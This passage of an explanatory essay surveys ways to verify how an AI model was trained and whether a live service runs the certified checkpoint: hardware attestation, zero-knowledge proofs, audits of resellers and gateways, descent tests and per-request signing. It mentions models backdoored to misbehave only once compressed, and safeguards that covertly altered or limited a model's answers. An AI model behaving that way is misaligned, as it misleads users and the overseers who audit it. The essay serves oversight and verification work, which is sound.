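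AICert uses a different chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which records hashes of a computer's software as the machine starts. Millet's *AICert v1.0* describes AICert as a tool for binding a model's weights to its training code and data. The TPM keeps its measurements in registers, and AICert uses the last two, one for the hash of the training inputs and the other for the hash of the final weights. The TPM then signs all the measurements. According to Mithril Security, the company that developed AICert, the resulting certificates contain "irrefutable proof of model provenance".

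That claim is too strong. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* explains that the TPM on a rented machine is usually virtual, with software from the cloud provider doing the chip's job. A dishonest provider could presumably make that software sign something false, so Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* includes the cloud provider among the parties that users have to trust. It also warns that AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and that somebody must check the contents of both separately. An auditor must therefore still read the files to support Millet's claim that developers can finally prove they used no copyrighted data.

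AICert is still a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning. Mithril Security tells people not to use it in production and lists support for graphics processors as "coming soon".

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes current graphics processors that join the main processor's protected area and encrypt the links between them. The main processor reports which software it loaded. The graphics processor adds its own signed report and releases its encryption keys only after the signatures are verified. The graphics processor's report doesn't identify the training run. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that, for NVIDIA's previous generation, the report lets a relying party confirm that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA one running in confidential mode. Evidence about the training program has to come from the main processor.

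*Trusting What You Cannot See* calls protecting a whole frontier run this way impractical, because large models need many machines and often several kinds of processor, not all of which have a protected mode. Its system trains on ordinary hardware and then repeats selected parts in a protected area on the provider's machines. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the checking happens during training. A small protected program holds the weights, the optimizer's state and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted graphics processor, and repeats some of them to check the answers. In effect, both systems use protected hardware to do the auditor's replay. The developer doesn't have to show its data to a person, but the odds of catching a single false step are no better than before.

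Ownership of the machines also matters. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation gives no evidence of where the chip is. A chip on an attacker's workbench can send a report as valid as one from a guarded data centre, and an attacker can combine reports from different machines to give a false picture. The paper proposes tying the chip's report to a second one from the data centre's own equipment, so that the infrastructure provider vouches for the location. This could help if the developer of C rented its machines. If the developer owned the data centre, both reports would come from its own equipment, so the second would not be independent evidence.

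Even in an ordinary cloud rental, the sources of evidence may not be very independent of each other. In Microsoft's example, a protected machine in its cloud produces evidence, a verification service checks it, and a key store uses the result to decide whether to release secrets. All three are Microsoft products. That is fine for a customer who mainly wants to keep data away from hackers, but a foreign regulator would probably want its own verifier.

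The chip manufacturer is in an even stronger position, because every check ultimately relies on its certificate. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked signing keys would undermine the system, and cite an attack that extracted such keys from Intel's chips. Someone with a leaked key could sign a report about a training run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also raise the political objection that only a few companies make these chips, and states may refuse to base an international agreement on any one firm's products.

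*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that secure chips alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. This seems too harsh for a system like Laminator, because its program hashes the dataset and trains on it in the same protected area. The argument is right about systems in which the chip reports only on the code. No chip can report on training that took place on other machines.

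### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind auditor has two balls that look identical to her, and the developer says they are different colours. She hides them behind her back, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the developer could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know what they are.

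To prove a claim about an AI model, the developer turns a calculation into a long list of small equations, commits to the secret numbers in them, and produces a proof that every equation holds. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments, which is usually much faster than repeating the calculation. The developer writes this evidence itself, but has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. Relying parties need to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not a chip maker or installer.

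*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the method to a simpler kind of model, defines what a proof of training should guarantee. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the committed model. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. A proof like this for R would establish that C came from the committed data by the stated method, with no sampling, but it wouldn't show the regulator whether the developer had carried out other runs.

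The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B's run would take more than two years, and OPEN-1B is 160 times larger than that image model. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs just under a second per step at 10 million parameters, but they still consider such methods too slow in practice. So most current work on language models proves less than the whole training run.

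Akgül and colleagues' system covers only fine-tuning. The developer starts from a public model and commits to a list of its data sources, their licences and any limits on how much to use from each. The system then proves that each update followed the declared procedure on the committed data, and combines the proofs into one file of about 4 to 6 megabytes. To keep the equations manageable, it changes only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, and replaces some of the arithmetic with approximations, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

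Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the auditor could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps one after another would take the developer roughly two to four days. A company that adapts a public model for hospitals might accept that delay. The proof would show that the company had used only the data it declared, but not how someone else had trained the public model.

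Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, tests the trained model without proving any training steps. The developer commits to C's weights before the auditor chooses some test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts that text, without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor working for the hospital could set a pass mark between the two.

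They estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. They timed individual operations on made-up numbers of the right size and added up the results, so they haven't yet shown a complete proof for a real model at that speed.

The name, which stands for "proof of training", is misleading because the system proves how a checkpoint performs, not how the developer made it. The proof would be just as valid if the developer of C had stolen the model or distilled it from a competitor's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each update followed the committed data and weights from proofs that the result has some property. A proof about performance may be enough for the hospital, but the regulator needs one about R itself.

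A proof about R would usually expose the training procedure, which AI companies guard closely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that ordinary proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof.

### A combined design for a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to solve these problems together. Their design, published in June 2026, has the developer commit to its procedure, combines taps with sampled proofs, and keeps the procedure secret. It would work in this order:

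1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a detailed description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the committed description. This "genesis proof" ties the paperwork to a real calculation.
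3. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Taps separately hash the messages between servers.
4. Once the chain is final, the auditor signs it and reveals the random number, which determines the steps and values to check.
5. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, repeats the step and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the repeated values match the published hashes, that a random selection of them follow from the declared calculation, and that values sent between servers match what the tap recorded.

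The auditor never sees the procedure, the weights or the data. The proof also covers the arithmetic that the graphics processors performed, including the rounding, whereas most earlier systems prove a slightly different calculation in whole numbers.

The most useful part for the regulator may be a running total of computation. The developer commits to a maximum before the run, and each proof includes the total so far and shows that it is below the maximum. A developer could try to hide computation by training on more data than it declared. If it used ten times the declared amount, nine in ten steps would involve undeclared data, and two random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. Extra steps would show up in the tap's count.

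However, the basic design doesn't establish where the starting weights came from. A developer could do most of the training on another cluster, commit to the partly trained model as its "starting weights" and have the auditor certify the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention an extension that would address this, but it isn't ready. OPEN-1B solved the problem by publishing its random seed, but to regenerate weights from a seed, an outsider also has to know the model's architecture, which this design keeps secret.

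Their cost estimates are for a training run costing $100 million, at the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Estimated cost | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of the training budget | Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | A projection for software that still needs optimising |
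| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1%, for 81 terabytes | 810 gigabytes for each step |
| Proofs for the sampled checks | About 0.33% | An assumed proving speed |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their own figure is lower mainly because their system proves only a sample of the calculation, and they accept that a single carefully chosen false step would probably go undetected. The 81 terabytes cover only a moving window of recent steps. If the auditor wants to check older steps, the developer has to keep everything or rebuild the weights from full checkpoints.

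They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, around mid-2029, and that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on progress on several of thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem is proving a complete training step, including the gradients, in the processors' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a language model with a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

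Hardware faults could also complicate the verdict. Processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a run of this size might have between 100 and 1,000 such flips. One flipped bit looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an auditor couldn't reasonably accuse the developer of fraud over a single mismatch. A dishonest developer might also pass off its changes as faults.

The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, and the last two are central to current frontier models. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The route depends on the data, as does the traffic on the cables, so the developer can't describe the exact calculation in advance.

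In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and trains on them according to how well they score. This training data doesn't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. An auditor would have to verify how the model generated each answer and how the developer scored it. If another model did the scoring, that model would need its own certified training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems and code.

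## Tying a running service to a checkpoint

Suppose the developer has signed C, and replays, taps and proofs have left no reasonable doubt that C came from R. The hospital group still doesn't know whether C is the model answering its questions. The certificate covers a file, and the developer could store that file on one machine and run a different model on another.

An apostille becomes invalid once somebody detaches it from its document. A certificate for C is, in effect, detached from the start. Its hash ties it to the checkpoint file, but the hospital receives only the model's answers, which the hash doesn't cover.

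### Who holds the weights

If the hospital ran the model on its own machines, it could hash the files whenever the server started and compare the hashes with the signed manifest. Somebody might still load the wrong model by mistake, but the hospital could investigate its own staff and equipment.

When another company hosts a model with public weights, the customer can't inspect the host's machines. But an auditor can download the same weights, run them and compare the answers with the host's.

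The developer of C offers only an interface and keeps the weights secret, so the hospital has nothing to compare the answers with. The hospital could ask the developer to give an auditor a copy of the weights, or to use hardware that reports which model it has loaded. People who buy a closed model through a reseller can also compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's interface. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has swapped the model.

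### What counts as the same model

Researchers disagree about which changes a host can make to a model before it counts as a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts a compressed copy as a substitute, along with smaller models, models from other families and further-trained variants. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still considers a host honest if it serves an 8-bit copy, and it accepts some 4-bit copies as legitimate too. A host serving an 8-bit copy could therefore pass an audit under the second definition and fail one under the first.

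Compression can also be a security problem. Sharif mentions research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once compressed, with a success rate of 88.7%. His draft standard would have the developer record the largest error that compression caused in each layer, so that recipients could reject a copy with suspiciously large errors.

A provider can also change a model's answers considerably without altering the original weights, so the hash of the main file stays the same. One way is to add a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, such as an instruction never to recommend a drug dose. Another is to add an adapter, a small set of extra weights like those that LoRA trains. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the model's hash covers the adapter too, and the record for each answer includes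 the system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a single published identifier that commits the provider to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each next token.

For the hospital, "the same model" should probably mean that all of these match what it tested, apart from differences the certificate explicitly allows. A regulator that only wants to know whether the service descends from R could accept a looser definition. Neither definition works for a service that sends different requests to different models, because there is no single model to match.

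### Claude Fable 5

One product name can openly cover several checkpoints. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some blocked requests to an Opus model. At the launch in June 2026, that model was the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two product names can also refer to the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do.

The arrangement has kept changing. After suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic redeployed it with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's help page, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, while blocked requests about offensive hacking still went to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, its own apps and platform got the new version before the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so for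 a while the model that answered a question could depend on where the customer had bought access.

In the apps, a conversation also stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. If a pharmacist asks about a toxin and then asks for help with a staff rota, Opus may handle both requests.

A truthful certificate for such a product would need to list:

- the hash of the main checkpoint and of every fallback model, in the compressed form that the service uses
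- the system prompts and adapters for each model
- the kinds of request that go to each fallback, and the version of the classifiers that decide
- how the customer learns which model answered
- the apps and clouds that the certificate covers, and the dates on which it applies

Most of these entries could be hashes, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish its prompts or classifiers. Each checkpoint would also need its own attestation about its training run, much as a degree certificate with two signatures needs two apostilles.

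Even a complete list of checkpoints can omit safeguards that change a model's answers. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised soon after the launch for safeguards that altered answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. Fortune (2026) describes a policy, which Anthropic then withdrew, that covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research. Anthropic now visibly switches suspected distillation requests to an Opus model. If Fable's own weights produced the altered answers, a certificate that named only the checkpoint would have been correct throughout.

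### Audits of resellers and gateways

Some services switch models without telling anyone. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers. They tested three of the services on eight models each with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions.

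In 11 of the 24 cases, LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised. In three more, it identified the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted another model. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the eleven mismatches. But six services are a small basis for an error rate. Some of the mismatches also point to a better model than the customer paid for. For example, LLMmap identified one reseller's GPT-5-mini as GPT-5. Resellers have little reason to make that substitution, and LLMmap may have confused two closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say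 that a match supports a conclusion about the model's identity but doesn't prove it.

LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own interface. For a hospital, this is the most worrying result Zhang and colleagues report. They couldn't establish the cause. Whatever it was, a certificate that correctly named the model would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

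Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, companies that sell many developers' models through one interface. They collected 275 answers per model from each gateway and trained classifiers to recognise 24 models. The classifiers recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service, and between 13% and 97% of those from the nine gateways that offered GPT-5. A low share suggests that another model gave many of the answers, but doesn't show which one.

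These audits can't support a general claim about AI services. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and such sellers have much less to lose than a large developer. Both audits also tested services at one point in time, so a reseller that passed one week may have switched models the next. Both used the developer's own interface as the standard, so they would have missed any substitution by the developer.

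### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor who holds the weights can compare a service with their own copy of the model instead of with the developer's interface. Cai and colleagues put the same 100 questions to commercial hosts and to their own copy, with both set to always pick the likeliest next token. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the copy, probably because of differences in rounding and software.

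Statistical tests allow for such differences, but some are weak. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's answers from the original's, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. Model equality testing, which compares two large samples of text, became useless when a host replaced only a fifth of the answers with those of a compressed copy.

Mei and colleagues designed their test for hosts that substitute only some answers. It relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the reference copy can measure how surprising it finds each answer. The test has three steps:

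1. The auditor sends 200 questions and scores each answer by how much more surprising it is than the reference copy's own answers would typically be, measured in standard deviations.
2. The auditor adjusts the reference copy's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the scores average about zero. This allows for honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
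3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce, the host fails.

In one version of the test, a host fails if more than five of the 200 answers stand out. A host that sends 10% of requests to another model will substitute about 20 answers.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers and tried the test on 26 ordinary hosts that they classed as honest. The test flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They then replaced some answers with ones from other models, in 16 combinations of model and question type. With 10% of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

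The test's weakest result was for the substitution the hospital has most reason to fear, an older release of the same model. When Mei and colleagues mixed in long answers from the previous release, taken from the developer's own platform, the test caught the switch at most 7% of the time, even with 400 questions and a quarter of the answers replaced. On short answers, it flagged hosts that served 4-bit copies in no more than 1.3% of audits. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt. The hospital might well consider such a prompt harmless and the older release a breach of contract.

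*AgentProv* (2026) proposes a different test for models that work as agents, because a test based on text can falsely accuse an honest provider. The test compares which software tools the model chooses in set situations, and it rejected all 630 pairs of different checkpoints. Interpreting that result also requires the false-alarm rate, since a test that rejected everything would also score 100%.

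For C, all of this depends on an auditor having the secret weights. The auditor also has to make its questions look like the hospital's because, as Cai and colleagues warn, a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Tests of descent

Other tests look for traces that training leaves in a model. They need no signed statement about the model, but they show only that it descends from a given checkpoint, not that it is that checkpoint.

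*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. An auditor who knows the order in which R used its training data can sample passages from that data and measure the probability the service's model assigns to each one. If later passages tend to get higher probabilities, the model probably descends from R. A model from an unrelated run should show no such trend, because developers usually shuffle their training data at random.

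The trend is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a million passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01, ten times larger, is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong trend arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. The test also worked when they could see only the text a model produced and not its probabilities, as is the case with many services.

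They also found an apparently false statement in a model's documentation. According to that documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. But what the model had memorized matched the order of the original dataset, with odds of about 10⁶⁰ to one against a coincidence. The test didn't require an admission or access to training logs, but it was possible only because the data and its order were public.

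The developer of C could make a similar test possible by committing to R's data order before training and later revealing part of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. An auditor could then query the live service to learn whether its model descends from R. This one test would check both the link from run to checkpoint and the link from checkpoint to service. The commitment has to come before training because the developer could otherwise take any finished model, sort some texts by the likelihood the model assigns them, and present the result as R's data order.

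Even a successful test wouldn't show that the service runs C itself. An earlier checkpoint from late in the run would probably pass, and so would a model the developer had fine-tuned from C.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares the weights of two models directly. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, which differ from one another because their starting weights are random. Training changes the units but usually leaves them in the same positions. Suppose a layer has five units, and the auditor pairs each one with the most similar unit in the other model. If the models are related, each unit pairs with the one in the same position. If they aren't, the pairing is random, and the chance of all five positions matching is 1 in 120, or practically zero for a layer with thousands of units.

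Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the original training, and the test still matched it to its parent. Someone could hide a model's origin from this version of the test by rearranging the model's units, which doesn't affect its answers. A second version still works after this rearrangement because it compares two sets of weights in each layer that have to be rearranged together. It also identified which layers of a larger Llama model had been used in a smaller one.

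Their definition counts two runs as related if they have the same starting weights, even if they used different data, so the test can't distinguish R from a sister run. A model distilled from a competitor's answers counts as independent if it began with its own random weights. The hospital can't use this test without a copy of the service's weights.

### Attested serving

Hardware can supply the direct link that these tests lack, if the provider cooperates. An ordinary chip report isn't enough, though. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that remote attestation certifies which software a device has installed but gives no guarantee about what it computes afterwards. The record also has to cover the individual answer. Recent designs would work for C roughly like this:

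1. A protected machine starts a server program whose source code is public, and the chip includes the program's hash in its signed report.
2. The server loads C's secret weights, hashes them once and adds the result to the evidence.
3. For every answer, the machine signs a record that ties together the weights' hash, the request and the answer.
4. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the weights' hash with the register entry for C.

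The hospital can trust the hash because anyone can read the server's code and confirm that it hashes the weights it uses. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this combination of open server code and secret weights. In its design, a second program also tests the same weights in a protected machine and certifies their score, for example on resistance to malicious instructions. The hospital could then learn that the model in use earned that score, without anyone outside the developer seeing the weights. *KNOX* (2026) uses the third step to stop a provider from silently swapping one of several models that work together.

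Running a model in a graphics processor's secure mode costs some speed, and the measurements vary widely:

| Test | Processor | Loss of throughput in secure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | NVIDIA H100 | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | NVIDIA H100 | 2.9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | NVIDIA H100 | 17.7% and 21.1%, for two models |
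| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, well configured | NVIDIA B200 | 1–3% |
| The same benchmark, standard software | NVIDIA B200 | 30–40% |

Busy services lose less because each transfer into the protected area serves many requests. Judging by the B200 figures, configuration matters more than hardware, but the figures come from Confidential.ai, a company that presumably has an interest in reporting a low loss. A developer that tuned its software well could probably keep the loss to a few per cent, which is less than many would save by cheating.

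Customers who go through a gateway have another link to check. *AEX* (2026) would attach a signature that ties a request to its answer and distinguishes unauthorised changes from rewriting the customer has accepted. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that runs in a protected machine. Checking the gateway and opening a secure connection usually took under 9 milliseconds, once per session, while a typical answer took over 3 seconds. The trial covered only 30 live requests. It certified the route to the provider but not the model, because the provider still supplied the model's name.

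*FlashProve-Next* aims to work without special chips. The provider would attach a mathematical proof to each answer, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the weights or even the number of layers. The proof would tolerate small numerical differences and a limited share of irregular tokens, so the customer would need to know what limits the provider had set.

### Per release, per day or per request

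How much the hospital can learn also depends on how often someone issues a certificate. Suppose the hospital sends 100 requests an hour, day and night, and the developer quietly uses a smaller model between two and four every afternoon, when demand is high. At 3:10 one afternoon, a doctor asks about a drug interaction and gets a wrong answer.

With one certificate per release, the hospital knows that the developer launched the service with C on 2 June. The certificate is accurate, but it isn't evidence of what happened that Tuesday.

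With one certificate per day, the hospital asks for a fresh chip report at a random moment. The smaller model runs for two hours out of 24, so the chance of catching it on a given day is 1 in 12, or about 8%. Over 30 days the chance rises to 93%, if the developer runs the smaller model every day. The hospital would then know only that something was wrong at the moment of the check, not which other answers to review. The developer could also keep one machine running C just to answer these checks.

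With a certificate for every request, the hospital holds 2,400 records for that Tuesday, 2,200 with C's hash and 200 with a different one. The hospital can look up the doctor's question, see that a different model answered it, and review the other 199 answers. If the developer sends no certificates during those two hours, the gap is itself a warning. The records would also show which requests went to an openly declared fallback model.

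All of this assumes that the protected machine signs the records. Sharif's draft also provides a signature for every answer. The signature covers the hashes of the request, the answer and the weights, the time, and a running number. But the signing key belongs to the provider, and the draft doesn't require it to stay inside a protected chip. The developer could therefore put C's hash on the smaller model's answers, and the hospital would hold 2,400 valid signatures, 200 of them on false statements.

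## What remains when the developer is the issuer

The hospital's 200 false records all carry valid signatures because the developer holds the signing key. A developer that signs its own account of training run R could produce a false account just as easily. The case against treating such a record as an apostille has three steps:

1. An apostille informs the recipient because the certifier did not sign the underlying document and already knows the signature of the person who did.
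2. A developer that signs its own run record is both the signer and the certifier.
3. The developer's signature therefore adds no evidence that the record is true.

Most of this holds up, but the conclusion is too strong, and it doesn't quite follow from the comparison with apostilles.

### What a certifier contributes

A certifier has to be separate from the signer and know something the recipient doesn't. If the nurse asked a passer-by to certify the registrar's signature on the degree certificate, the passer-by would be independent but couldn't tell whether the signature was real. The registrar knows the signature better than anyone, but a second signature from the registrar wouldn't help a hospital that can't recognise the first. The purpose of an apostille is to pass on knowledge to people who lack it, and it has no effect in its own country, where people generally don't need it.

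A relying party that can already recognize the developer's signature does not need a certifier to confirm who signed. Suppose the hospital's lawyer collects the developer's public key in person when the two sides sign their contract. From then on, the hospital can check the developer's signatures at least as reliably as a Competent Authority could. Self-issue is therefore only a minor defect as far as who signed is concerned, and a careful exchange of keys can fix it.

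A developer can separate the roles internally, so that the training team writes the record and a release team compares the hashes before signing. This is worth doing, since the release team may notice that somebody has attached R's record to the wrong file. But both teams work for the developer, and an outsider can't tell whether the comparison took place.

The larger problem is that the argument treats proof of a document's origin as proof that its contents are true. The hospital believes the nurse's degree certificate because of who signed it, not because of the apostille. So a separate certifier wouldn't be enough to make the account of R credible. As with the director's statement about the pumps, the developer's word would still be the only evidence about R, even with a notary's certificate and an apostille attached.

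### A state also certifies its own officials

A serious objection to the comparison is that the apostille is also a form of self-certification, by the state. The registrar works for a state university, and the Competent Authority is an office of the same state, so a hospital abroad sees one part of a foreign government vouching for another.

The treaty does little to weaken this objection. Each state chooses its own Competent Authorities, so it could presumably pick a ministry that issues public documents itself. If a government wanted to give a spy a false identity, a registry office could issue the birth certificate and the Competent Authority could truthfully confirm the official's signature, without anyone outside the government checking either step.

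A developer could copy the apostille system by setting up an attestation office with specimen signatures from every training team, a numbered register and a ten-item form. Governments issue apostilles on the same basis, so rejecting the developer's version may seem arbitrary.

Part of the objection is correct. A state is the right body to certify who its registrars are, and needs no supervision to do so, because its own decision makes them registrars. The same applies when a company certifies which employees may speak for it and which keys they use. But whether C came from R depends on what happened on the developer's machines, which no later decision by the company can change. An apostille certifies almost only facts that a state can decide or check against its own files. The developer's attestation office would have to go beyond facts of this kind to be of any use to the regulator.

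The state's position differs from the developer's in three further ways, of unequal importance:

- **Legal designation.** A Competent Authority's designation takes effect when the Dutch foreign ministry receives notice of it, so the hospital can find out whether an office had the power to issue an apostille. A developer can publish a list of its signers, but unless a law or contract says otherwise, it can change the list whenever it likes.
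- **Treaty duties.** The treaty binds a Competent Authority to duties such as keeping its register. Existing parties also have six months to object to a new member, although HCCH says that objections are rare and that several states have withdrawn theirs. After those six months the treaty offers little protection, because it contains no penalties.
- **No stake in the content.** The official who issues the apostille usually gains nothing from the nurse's grade and may not have read the certificate. The developer's income may depend on what customers and regulators believe about R.

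The certifier's lack of a stake probably matters most, and a state can have a stake. If a government owned the developer and one of its ministries vouched for the account of R, the ministry would have much the same reason to mislead as the company. The objection succeeds for such a record. Self-certification by the state is tolerable for an ordinary degree certificate because the claim is small and the certifier has little reason to lie.

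### What a false statement could cost the developer

A developer's signature also adds some evidence, because a developer that expects a false statement to be exposed has a reason not to sign it. Former employees may leak documents, a court may order the company to disclose its files, or an auditor may replay part of the run. The signature makes the statement hard to disown, and a public log prevents the developer from quietly replacing it.

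This idea is central to SCITT, a general design for public registers of signed statements about products and their components. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* argues that reputable issuers have an incentive to review their statements carefully before signing them. A reviewer asked what makes an issuer "reputable". The question matters because the incentive depends on the issuer having a reputation to lose. IETF describes SCITT's purpose more modestly, as making statements signed by a single issuer easier to audit and their issuers more accountable.

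An example with invented numbers helps explain when a signature is evidence. Suppose 100 developers each prepare an account of a training run, and 80 of the accounts are true. Of the 80 developers with true accounts, 76 sign. If signing has no consequences, 19 of the 20 developers with false accounts sign too. Then 80% of the 95 signed accounts are true, the same share as among all 100, so the regulator learns nothing from a signature about whether an account is true.

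Now suppose the fear of exposure leaves only 8 of the 20 willing to sign a false account. Then 76 of the 84 signed accounts, or about 90%, are true. Refusing to sign becomes even more informative, because only 4 of the 16 unsigned accounts are true. A missing signature means much less if honest developers often don't bother to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used an earlier signing feature, so a missing signature there was little reason for suspicion.

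The chance of exposure needed to deter a developer from lying depends on how much it would gain from the lie and lose if caught. Su and colleagues, whose system takes a deposit from the developer, assume that everyone chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a false account of R's computation would save the developer $30 million in testing and delay, while exposure would cost it $200 million. Under their assumption, the developer would lie whenever the chance of exposure was below 15%. Doubling the penalty would halve that threshold, but if nobody can ever discover the truth, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

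The objection therefore corrects the argument, but it does not justify letting developers issue their own certificates. A developer's signature can be evidence that a claim is true only to the extent that outside evidence could later contradict the claim. The developer can reduce the risk of contradiction in several ordinary ways. It can describe its training data as "licensed and public data", which is too vague to disprove, instead of listing datasets that could be checked. It can also delete its checkpoints, which saves storage but prevents anyone from replaying the training run. Su and colleagues have to assume that the developer keeps this evidence available.

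Contradictions do happen. A test exposed the apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, but it needed public data, which the developer of C doesn't provide. Contradictions also tend to come late. A court case in three years might compensate the hospital, but it wouldn't help a doctor who has to decide today whether to rely on an answer.

### A registry that a laboratory keeps for itself

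*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes a registry of training runs. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built it while adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The registry covers five stages: continued training on general text about the subject, fine-tuning on example tasks, conversion of the weights to a common format, deployment, and testing.

When a stage finishes, the software writes a manifest, a file that lists the inputs, outputs and settings actually used. It saves one copy beside the output and another in a central registry. If a benchmark score drops, the team can follow the manifests back from the test to the deployed weights, then to the fine-tuning run and the checkpoint it started from.

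The registry also keeps a model's identity separate from the service's name and address. The team can put a new version behind the same address and still know which weights are there, because the manifest in the weights folder identifies them. The hospital wants to know nearly the same thing about C, but it sees only the name and address.

Each link between stages has a label for how the team established it:

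| Label | How the link was made |
|---|---|
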